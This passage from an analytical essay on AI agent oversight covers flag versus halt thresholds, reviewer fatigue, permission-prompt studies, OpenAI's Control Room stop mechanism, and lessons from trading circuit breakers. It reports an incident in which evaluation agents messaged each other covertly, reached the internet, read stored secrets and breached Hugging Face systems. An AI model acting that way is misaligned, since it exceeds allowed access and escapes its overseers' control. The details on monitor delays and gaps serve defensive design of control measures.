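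That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the radar all the time, so the alert is a backup to their own judgment, and they can tell almost at once whether it is right. Also, about half of the alerts were true, a far better record than most hospital monitors have. The study gives much less reason to expect controllers to stay alert when almost all alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes such a system at a West African center, where 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months were false.

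A person who reviews flags from 10,000 agent runs is in nearly the opposite position to a US controller. The reviewer wasn't watching the run before the flag arrived, and nearly all the flags are false. A developer working alongside a single agent is closer to the controller's position, and the cry-wolf effect may be weaker there.

### Setting the threshold for the monitor and the reviewer together

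In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Robert Sorkin and David Woods (1985) analyzed an automatic detector and the person who checks its alarms as one system. They showed that the best threshold for the detector alone is generally not the best for the pair, because extra alarms take attention from the ones that matter.

Suppose the reviewers in the example fleet can read 50 flags a day properly, and pick them at random if there are more. They recognize every harmful run that they read about. With the bell-curve monitor from earlier, the pair performs as follows:

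| Flag threshold | Flags on harmless runs a day | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs flagged and read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 668 | 93% | 7% |
| 50 | 227 | 84% | 18% |
| 55.8 | 49 | 66% | 66% |
| 60 | 13 | 50% | 50% |

If a company assumes its reviewers are perfect (q = 1), the cost formula puts the flag threshold at 45. The monitor would then flag 93% of harmful runs, but the reviewers would read only about 7% of them. At a threshold of 55.8, the monitor flags fewer harmful runs, but the monitor and reviewers together catch nine times as many. Turan reached a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires with each request, with no real people involved. A guard that sent every action to this reviewer was less safe than one that sent fewer.

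Most of this loss comes from reading flags at random. If reviewers read the highest-scoring flags first, they catch 66% at any threshold up to 55.8, provided that urgent flags don't wait in the queue. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, helps them do this by showing how likely the danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent.

Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988. Participants steered a moving marker while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a problem, and an automatic monitor used color or synthetic speech to signal how likely a problem was. The graded alarms helped participants divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their workload. In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary two-state alarms. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, followed its alerts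 more often and did better at both the alarm task and their other task.

Grading also seems to work outside the laboratory, since staff in the Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms 12 times as fast. But people may come to treat the lowest grade as no alarm at all. If a monitor puts a harmful run in that grade, the company should expect a response about as often as if the monitor had not flagged it.

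### How people respond to AI agents' requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before each sensitive action. These prompts provide the most direct evidence about agent oversight, though they differ from flags because the agent waits for an answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

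Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Someone protecting their own files would probably be more careful. Even so, q could be several times higher than 13.6% for real users and still be under 50%.

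Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is much weaker evidence. If 99.9% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve more than 97%. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but they may reject a plan just because they would rather do the job another way. It is more worrying that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, so q for a prompt in those sessions is zero.

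*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could contain any code. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often review works.

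A smaller experiment suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant running a day's errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

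People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven worth refusing. Another group saw only ten prompts, because a model had let eight harmless actions through. This raised the share of prompts worth refusing from 39% to 70%. If people had matched their refusals to that share, they would have refused more often, but they blocked slightly fewer of the seven, 53.9%. People who set their own rules for when the assistant should ask did worst. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked 40% of the seven.

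Each person spent about two minutes on all of this, hardly long enough to get tired or learn how reliable the prompts are. Many people approved these actions because they seemed helpful. For example, 88% of those who saw every prompt allowed the assistant to call the airport. Fewer prompts can't help when the reviewer doesn't recognize the problem. Still, participants refused unwanted actions far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, perhaps partly because the prompts described each action in plain language.

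A company also shouldn't treat an approval as proof that an action was safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep work moving. If a company retrained its monitor on those approvals, the monitor would stop flagging the kinds of actions that users had begun approving without reading the flags.

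### What carries over from nurses

The most useful lesson from hospitals is probably that a few sources can cause most of the alarms. One patient caused nearly half of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, and changing two settings would have quieted another patient's alarms. In an agent fleet, one kind of database job might cause most of the flags. Fixing the monitor's settings for that job could cut flags sharply without raising the threshold for anything else.

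The response times carry over less well to agents. A nurse can often see within seconds whether a patient is in trouble, while a reviewer has to open a log and work out what the agent was trying to do. Nurses also have only a few patients each and know them, whereas flags about agents often go to engineers who are busy with something else, much like the warning emails that staff at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to act on in 2012. An agent in the example fleet finishes its run in 33 minutes, so a response that would be slow but adequate on a ward could easily come after the run has ended.

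The company does have one advantage, which is that it can pause a run until the reviewer answers, and nobody can pause a patient.

### Choosing a value for q

A company that hasn't measured q should not assume it is 0.9. The agent studies found values from about 0.05 to 0.6, measured with prompts that pause the agent until the person answers. A flag based on the same evidence would probably do no better, since the person also has to notice it in time.

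At 0.6, with the costs used earlier, the formula gives a threshold of 0.017% probability of harm for flagging a run and 0.22% for halting it. At 0.136, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the thresholds are 0.074% and 0.104%, so a flag is the best choice only in a very narrow range. At 0.05, a flag is never the best choice, and the monitor should halt the run when the probability of harm passes 0.1% and otherwise do nothing.

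Each flag may also lower q for the next one. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of harmful runs, and an extra 50 flags a day lower q from 17% to 5%. That adds about 96 units of missed harm a day, or nearly 2 units per extra flag. With this much fatigue, a flag would do more damage than a needless halt.

**Needless halts can cause fatigue too.** Someone who has resumed 150 harmless runs may resume the next one without reading anything, and if that run is harmful, the halt has only delayed the harm. Anthropic's experiment directly supports this objection, because its testers approved dangerous commands while the agent was paused for their approval.

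Let h be the chance that the reviewer keeps a harmful run stopped. If every pause loses one unit of work and a harmful run does 1,000 units of damage, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.1%/h. That threshold is 0.1% if the reviewer always keeps harmful runs stopped. With h at 13.6%, it rises to 0.74%, so a company that expects its staff to press "resume" by reflex needs about seven times as high a probability of harm to justify a pause.

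Whether the monitor should pause the run or flag it then depends on how fatigue affects reviewers. If they read carefully but late, a flag loses most of its value, while a pause loses very little. If they answer at once without reading, both fail equally often, and the flag is better because it doesn't stop the run. For a run with a 1% probability of harm, the pause is better only if h is at least nine percentage points higher than q. The hospital studies mostly found late responses, while the studies of permission prompts found careless ones.

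Careless answers are a reason to change who resumes a run and how. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit from its output, since someone who does has a reason to let it continue. It also suggests moving people between tasks, which fits Bonafide and colleagues' finding that responses slowed over a shift. A permanent halt removes the "resume" button, but the work then has to be repeated.

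The paper also proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which would let a company measure h instead of guessing it. If h is about 14%, a hundred planted cases would estimate it to within seven percentage points. Planting errors might also raise h. With the bell-curve monitor at its best two-choice threshold, fewer than 1% of paused runs are harmful. Ten planted cases a day would raise the share that a reviewer should stop to about 8%, which would give people who match their responses to an alarm's reliability more reason to read each case.

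## How AI developers move from a flag to a halt

A person can read a flag promptly, understand most of it and still let the agent carry on. This happened at OpenAI on Saturday 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### The alerts of June and July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the alerts and how staff responded to them. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws.

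| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that nobody needs to stop the run. |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage, which heavy activity by the agents had caused in a shared software service. Staff take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
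| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detects unusual account activity. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |

Staff investigated the alert, traced it to the right test, and found that the agents were using a shared service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. On 27 June they let the run continue, possibly because scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking test. Alarm fatigue doesn't explain that decision, since staff had looked into the alert. The response probability q therefore depends on people's judgment as well as their attention.

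Some people at the company already had part of the missing context. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the same kind of message board, and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognize the significance of the messages.

The alert on 19 July was correct, but the halt came late. The alert was raised just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began stopping runs five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the company's machines. Three minutes before the first stop, they solved one of the test problems they had been given.

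### What would have stopped the run on 27 June

The monitor raised an alarm on 27 June, so lowering its threshold would have made no difference. The outcome depended on how dangerous the run had to look before staff would stop it.

The cost rule gives a rough upper limit for that threshold. Suppose stopping the run would have wasted one day of testing. Partly because of the incident, OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. If a day of that training is worth the same as a day of testing, and nothing else counts, the incident wasted the equivalent of 14 days of testing. Stopping the run in time would have wasted only one, so the threshold is 1/14, or about 7%. The true figure is probably much lower, because training a frontier model costs more than testing one and the calculation ignores the harm to Hugging Face.

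At a threshold of 7%, the company should accept up to 13 needless halts for each one that prevents an incident. If it had two such alerts a week and stopped the test every time, it would lose about 104 days of testing a year. Five research projects that each stood idle for three weeks would lose about the same amount, 105 days in total. On 18 August, several weeks after OpenAI began a pause across its research clusters, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still paused.

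The company could have avoided many of those needless halts by using what it knew about the tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A rule that stopped agents for scanning the network only when they were working on one of the 198 would not have affected the other 78% of tasks. OpenAI identified this pattern only afterwards, but the test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible.

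**A halt on 27 June might not have prevented the incident.** OpenAI cut the agents off from the service on 5 July, repaired the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the public internet just after midnight. If a halt has only a one in five chance of leading someone to fix the underlying problem, the 7% threshold rises to 36%. The conditions for resuming a run can therefore matter more than the score at which the monitor stops it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

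### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an alert for something like a likely violation of a critical security boundary stops the run unless staff can conclusively show that the alert is false. In June, the run continued by default, and staff had to find a reason to stop it.

Under the cost rule, someone who halts a run only when harm looks more likely than not treats a needless halt as being as bad as a late one. If they must instead be 99% sure that the run is harmless to let it continue, they treat a late halt as about 100 times as bad as a needless one. "Conclusively" suggests a standard at least that strict.

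Whether the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alert. The scan happened, so in one sense the alert was true. But if "false" means the activity was harmless, the same people could have made the same mistake, although they would have needed more evidence to make it. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples include unauthorized coordination between agents, which is what the responders found that day. Such a list is useful because a tired person on call doesn't have to work out what the behavior means.

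The number of needless pauses depends on how quickly staff can clear an alert. Suppose they clear half of all false alerts within 20 minutes and are equally likely to clear an open alert in any given minute. Out of 20 false alerts, about seven would still be open after half an hour and lead to pauses. These pauses would average 29 minutes and total about three and a half hours. If staff took an hour to clear half of the alerts, 14 of the 20 would lead to pauses, totaling about 20 hours.

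It would often be better to pause the agent at once and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. With the faster staff, the 20 false alerts would then cause just under ten hours of pauses instead of three and a half, or about 19 extra minutes per alert, but a harmful agent would not keep running during that half hour. The longer pauses are worth accepting for a severe alert, provided that pausing doesn't destroy the work. Pausing at once may not have been practical in August, when OpenAI was still developing tools to find and stop every run of a given type quickly.

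OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time. If staff answer 90% of pages in time and stop 80% of the harmful runs they examine, q is 72% without the automatic stop and 82% with it. If they answer only half of the pages in time, q is 40% without it and 90% with it.

The system with the automatic stop catches more harmful runs when staff answer fewer pages, because staff can misjudge a harmful run as safe, while an unanswered page always ends the run. Harmless runs also end when nobody answers, so researchers will want somebody to answer. People may then acknowledge pages without reading them just to keep their experiments running. Requiring a written reason for letting a run continue would make that harder. All three alerts in the table came at a weekend, when an automatic stop is probably most useful.

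### Adding up the delays

The 30 minutes for a decision are only part of the delay. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity, and a stop order then takes up to 35 seconds to work. The table adds these to the average time the CUSUM detector described earlier needs to gather evidence, using the example fleet's ten seconds per action.

| Stage | Time | Actions taken meanwhile |
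|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the threshold | about 3 minutes | 18 |
| The system sends an alert | up to 30 minutes | 180 |
| Staff decide | up to 30 minutes | 180 |
| The stop takes effect | up to 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |
| Total | about 64 minutes | about 380 |

At its slowest, this process would stop an agent in the example fleet half an hour after the agent's 33-minute run had ended. The alert and the decision account for 94% of the delay. If the monitor could stop the agent by itself as soon as the score reached the threshold, the delay would fall to under four minutes.

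An hour is fast enough when harm takes days to develop, as it did in July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken half an hour to decide, they would have had most of a day to spare. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident. If staff had followed the 30-minute rule after the alert on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:34, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

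Stopping one run is also much quicker than stopping everything that might behave the same way. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Paying for several layers of monitoring

OpenAI's cascade checks every run with detectors that use little compute, and only some runs are examined in depth by investigators that use much more. Suppose the detectors add 1% to the compute used by every run. A reviewing model uses half as much compute as the run it reads, and reads a fifth of runs, which adds 10%. An investigator uses three times as much compute as the run it examines, but examines only 3% of runs, which adds 9%. Monitoring then adds 20% in total, which matches OpenAI's estimate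 of its own overhead, although the real split between layers may be quite different. Sending every run to the investigator would add 300%.

Even a 20% overhead is large when harm is rare. In the example fleet, it equals the computing used by 2,000 runs a day. The monitor described earlier, which catches 80% of harmful runs and halts 2% of harmless ones, saves about 600 units a day before subtracting this overhead, where a unit is the work lost in a needless halt. It is therefore worth having only if the computing for one run is worth less than 0.3 units. That seems likely when a halt mostly wastes people's time, but less so when it mostly wastes computing. OpenAI reports that the overhead varies a lot between training and evaluation jobs.

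A cascade also takes time, during which the agent keeps working. One solution is to pause the agent while the investigator reads. If the detectors raise an alarm on 18% of harmless runs, and each investigation takes two minutes, the agents in the example fleet spend 60 hours a day waiting, which is only about 1% of their roughly 5,600 working hours. In return, the pause stops a harmful agent from taking the 12 actions it could otherwise take in those two minutes. People only have to read the alarms that the investigator confirms, so these short pauses shouldn't cause alarm fatigue.

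*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes similar cascades that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built to catch people misusing a model rather than agents going wrong. Both start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Google DeepMind's screens for requests to help with cyberattacks and checks only what the user writes. Anthropic's screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checks the model's answers as well. A false alarm here usually means someone doesn't get an answer, while a needless halt can waste days of work, so an error rate that is fine for refusing requests could be far too high for halting agents.

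### Pausing a session and blocking an action

OpenAI's monitor for long sessions already pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to resume. A user who is at the keyboard and knows the task can decide quickly, so a needless pause causes little delay and the monitor can use a low threshold. The disadvantage is that the user wants the work finished and so has a reason to hope that the alarm is false. Severe alerts go to safety and security staff, who have less reason to hope so.

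OpenAI's judgment of what counts as severe also matters. In the replay test of this monitor, one of the cases it missed involved an agent that tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' machines. The agent failed, and OpenAI classed the case as low in severity. But the scan on 27 June was also exploration that had done no obvious harm yet. Exploration is easy to excuse but is often the earliest sign of something worse, so I expect a good monitor to keep a record of it and need less further evidence to halt the run.

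Blocking is more common with coding agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code also replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. When OpenAI tested its reviewer on some of the runs from the July incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The agents had no such reviewer in July because OpenAI ran its evaluations without the safeguards in its products.

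Blocking most harmful actions isn't enough if the agent keeps trying. If a reviewer blocks each harmful action 80% of the time and an agent makes five attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 67%. A company can reduce this risk by halting the run after a set number of blocks. The table assumes that the reviewer also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, that its errors are independent, and that one harmful action does the full 1,000 units of damage.

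| Halt the run after | Needless halts a day | Chance that a harmful action gets through | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | about 1,810 | 20% | about 2,010 |
| Two blocks | about 175 | 36% | about 535 |
| Three blocks | about 11 | 49% | about 500 |
| Never | 0 | 67% | about 670 |

Halting after two or three blocks is much better than halting after one, and somewhat better than never halting. But an agent that needs a harmless command for its task will often try it again after a block. Three blocks could be the monitor making the same mistake three times, and needless halts would rise well above 11 a day. Counting only blocks on different commands would help, although an agent can also make several versions of the same harmless request.

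The table also shows that when a single action can do all the damage, waiting for a third block before halting the agent lets nearly half of the harmful runs succeed. A company could halt the agent at the third block for ordinary commands, but at the first block if the reviewer blocks a payment or the deletion of a database.

### Stopping a job from Control Room

Once a monitor or a person has decided to halt a run, something has to carry out the decision. In OpenAI's research clusters, Control Room does this. According to 凤凰网, it works like this:

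1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It finds that the job has none and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check caches approvals and can briefly rely on an earlier one. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. Removing it would make little difference when staff take half an hour to decide, but in the example fleet it would cut the time to an automatic halt from about three and a half minutes to about three. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier-model research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

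Blocking further output stops the model from choosing new actions, but it doesn't undo earlier ones or necessarily stop programs the agent has already started. For example, a script that the agent launched to delete old files could keep running and do harm after the halt. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders also had to shut down six computing environments that the agents had created and remove 22 administrator accounts. A complete halt should therefore include stopping the agent's programs and withdrawing its credentials.

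If someone switches off or tampers with Control Room, or if it breaks, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service is back. Engineers call this failing closed. If it failed open instead, the jobs would carry on and nobody could stop them centrally.

The cost rule doesn't favor failing closed if breakdowns are random. In the example fleet, an ordinary run has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, well below the halt threshold of 0.1%. Stopping every run because of an unrelated software fault would therefore lose about ten times as much as it saved, unless a short pause is much less disruptive than a full needless halt.

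But breakdowns may not be random. The agents' activity caused the outage on 4 July. If losing the control system makes it ten times as likely that the runs are harmful, stopping them all is worthwhile, and an increase of that size seems quite plausible for agents with strong hacking skills. Failing closed also means that an agent gains nothing by disabling the system. However, Control Room has to be very reliable, because if it were down for even 0.1% of the year, OpenAI's frontier research would stop for almost nine hours.

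### Comparing the designs

| Design | What triggers a stop | Who decides | If nobody responds | Time to stop | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call practice in July | Staff conclude that the run is dangerous | On-call staff | The run continues | 5 h 34 min on 19 July | After repairs |
| 30-minute rule | Staff can't show that a severe alert is false | Safety, security and research staff | The run continues until OpenAI finishes the automatic stop | Up to about an hour | Staff approve it |
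| Session monitor | The agent seems to be crossing a user's limit or a safety boundary | The monitor | The session stays paused | When the monitor alarms | The user resumes it |
| Codex auto-review | One action looks risky | The reviewing model or the user | The action doesn't run | Before the action | The agent continues without it, or the user approves it |
| Offline-contact stop | A model in training reaches the internet | Automatic rule | The job stops | Up to 35 seconds after the stop order | Unclear |
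| Control Room failure | The control system fails or someone tampers with it | Automatic rule | Jobs stay stopped | At the next permission check | When Control Room recovers |

The most important difference is probably what happens if nobody responds. In July the agent continued by default. Most of the newer designs leave it stopped, so when a reviewer is slow, the company loses some work instead of being exposed to more harm.

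### Whether automatic halts need near-certain signals

The two automatic rules in the table, including the offline-contact stop that 日本時事新聞 reported, rely on signals that are rarely ambiguous. The 30-minute rule sends a suspicious pattern of behavior to people. It seems sensible to automate the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people.

Clear triggers are valuable. If OpenAI had had a working rule that halted any offline run when it connected to the internet, it could have stopped the agents' run just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the first breach of Hugging Face. Such a rule is also easy to test, because a company can make a forbidden connection on purpose and see whether the job stops. However, it only works where no run should ever connect, and some of OpenAI's research jobs had approved internet access.

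However, the signal shows with certainty only that a forbidden connection occurred. The run could still be harmless, for instance if an engineer had misconfigured the environment and the agent had downloaded a common software package. Even if nine in ten forbidden connections were harmless, stopping the job would still be right, because a 10% chance of harm is far above the halt threshold. For the same reason, a graded score that accurately indicates a 10% chance of harm should also stop the job.

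The same is true of much lower scores. Suppose a monitor gives a run a 5% probability of harm and q is 0.5. With the figures used earlier, a flag saves about 25 units on average and a halt saves about 49, so halting is better even though 19 out of 20 such halts would be needless.

There are two good objections to halting automatically at 5%:

- **The score may be wrong.** Monitors' stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. But at these costs, halting is better than flagging whenever the true probability is above 0.18%, so the monitor would have to exaggerate the danger nearly thirtyfold before the automatic halt became the worse choice. Errors that large are possible when harm is very rare.
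- **Some halts are very expensive.** At a 5% probability of harm, a flag becomes the better choice once a needless halt wastes more than about 26 units. Stopping a single coding session would rarely cost that much, but stopping a large training run easily could.

So the choice between flagging and halting should depend mainly on how disruptive a halt would be and how quickly people respond, rather than on how certain the signal is. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. Its session monitor already pauses work based on a graded judgment, and the monitors connected to Control Room can do the same. A severe alert about one agent should pause that agent at once. It makes more sense to have people decide whether to stop a whole training run, with an automatic stop if they don't respond.

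People would still decide when to resume, so reviewers' time limits how many automatic halts a company can handle. With q at 0.5, the cost rule produces 69 needless halts a day in the example fleet. At ten minutes each, checking them would take eleven and a half hours a day, or about one and a half full-time reviewers.

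## What trading halts show about fixed thresholds

Since 1988, stock exchanges have used circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically at published thresholds without waiting for a person to read an alert. They adopted these rules after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Exchanges and regulators have since changed the thresholds several times and published detailed accounts of the halts, so the record is much longer and more open than anything AI developers have.

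### The current US rules

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the breaker is meant for falls so severe that there may be no willing buyers left.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All trading halts for 15 minutes | No halt |
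| 13% | All trading halts for another 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A separate rule, limit up-limit down, covers single stocks. As the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains, a computer averages a stock's price over the last five minutes and sets a band around that average. No trade can take place outside the band. For large companies the band is usually 5% either way, so a stock averaging $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for low-priced shares.

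If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes under the LULD Plan, and the exchange can extend the pause by another five. In the terms used for agents, the band blocks single trades, and a halt follows only if the limit state lasts 15 seconds.

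The wait between a limit state and a trading pause prevents most pauses. In 2025, stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, or about one for every nine limit states. For the thousand or so largest companies, it was about one for every 50. If every limit state had immediately caused a pause, the market would have had about 389 pauses a day instead of 43.

A monitor could similarly block an agent's suspicious action for 15 seconds before deciding whether to halt the run. The bell-curve monitor halts 117 harmless runs a day at its best two-choice threshold. If this delay cleared eight in nine of them, 13 needless halts would remain, and the agents would wait a total of about half an hour a day. However, a limit state ends early because other traders offer better prices. A monitor gets no new evidence just by waiting, so something else, such as a stronger model,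 has to examine the action during those 15 seconds.

A substantive change to the single-stock rule came in 2026, after none took effect in 2025. Major US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading on 6 December, as ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set the rules for these hours in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Overnight price bands are generally 20% wide on each side, and touching one doesn't pause the stock. An exchange can still decide to halt a stock, and the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends.

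The exchanges gave their reason in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). A daytime pause ends with an auction that sets a new price, and they expect too few buyers and sellers at night for an auction to work. A company that runs agents overnight has a similar problem, because a paused run may have to wait until morning for a reviewer.

Even so, the company may still be right to halt as readily at night as during the day. Suppose a needless pause costs one unit during the day and seven at night, and the response probability q is 0.9 during the day and 0.1 at night. With the other figures as before, halting is better than flagging when the probability of harm exceeds 0.89% during the day or 0.77% at night. The thresholds are close because the higher cost of a pause at night is roughly offset by the lower chance that a flag will work. Blocking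 risky actions until morning could still be better than either halting or flagging.

### Thresholds that went stale

The first market-wide thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow. They stayed fixed while share prices rose, so each year a smaller percentage fall was enough to reach them.

| Date | First threshold | Size of fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points | 12% |
| July 1996 | 250 points | 4.5% |
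| January 1997 | 350 points | 5.4% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points | 4.54% |
| April 1998 | 10% | 10% |
| 2012 onwards | 7% | 7% |

People noticed the problem well before it caused a halt. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that the 250-point threshold had shrunk to a 4.1% fall, and that the SEC wanted the exchanges to agree on an increase as soon as possible. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in January 1997, nine months before the first halt. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the regulator also planned to review the thresholds at least once a year after the increase.

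On 27 October 1997, the Dow's fall reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 pm, which halted trading until 3:06. By 3:30 the index had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later concluded that the halts had been unnecessary. They pointed out that the Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers.

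The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. In an earlier SEC back-test, thresholds of 10% and 20% would have halted trading in only two events since 1915, the crashes of 1929 and 1987. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a market-wide halt. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Regulators responded with the 7% threshold and the single-stock bands.

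The threshold went up after a needless halt and down after a missed one. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, compares this history to a pendulum. Each change was a reasonable response to a bad day, but a single day provides very little data. Two crashes in 80 years were too few to show whether 10% was a better threshold than 8%.

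An agent's halt threshold can become outdated in the same way, and much faster. Suppose a company upgrades its agents, and the new model's harmless runs score five points higher on the bell-curve monitor because the model uses more unusual commands. If the threshold stays at 52.7, needless halts rise from 117 a day to about 384, although the agents are no more dangerous. An annual review would be far too slow if the company changes models every few months.

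Measuring scores against recent harmless runs would fix this, much as percentages fixed the Dow thresholds. But a moving baseline can hide slow harm. A large company's stock that fell 1% a minute would lose 45% of its value in an hour, yet it might never touch its 5% band, because the five-minute average would follow it down. The market-wide rule avoids this by comparing prices with the previous day's close. An AI company could likewise combine a score relative to recent runs with a fixed limit on, for example, how many records an agent deletes in one run.

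### More than a thousand halts in one day

On 24 August 2015, the single-stock rule caused 1,278 halts, about as many as in 30 average trading days in 2025. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's figures for that day.

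A fund's price should follow the value of what it holds. But that morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many stocks, and nearly half of the securities that the funds held there weren't trading at the open. Traders had trouble telling what the funds were worth, fund prices dropped, and the drops caused more halts. The exchange's safeguards for stocks had probably made things worse for the funds.

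The missing prices can't be the full explanation. The price of a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq stocks had opened on time. 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

Halts can also spread between agents when one depends on another's work. If the agent that supplies test results stops, the agents waiting for them may retry, fail and start to look suspicious. If each needless halt causes 0.5 more on average, the total doubles, from 117 a day to 234. At 0.9 more, it grows tenfold, to 1,170. A company can prevent much of this by recording which agents depend on which and letting the dependent ones wait instead of scoring their failed attempts.

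Of the 1,058 halts, 731 were repeats, in which a fund halted again after reopening. If the same share of agent halts (69%) were repeats, 117 harmless runs would produce about 377 halts. Resuming an agent without changing anything is likely to cause repeats, because the agent returns to whatever raised its score.

Exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. For example, if the auction that ends a pause would produce a price outside a set range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range, which gives traders more time to respond. A commenter quoted in the Federal Register (2017) expected the new process to lead to more accurate opening prices and make another halt soon after reopening less likely.

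The halts of March 2020 gave some evidence that this works. Two exchanges that list funds extended their auctions in this way after a market-wide halt, and Nasdaq didn't. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without the extension were more likely to pause again, both within five minutes of reopening and within 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, so the auctions may not account for the whole difference. Nasdaq has since adopted the extension.

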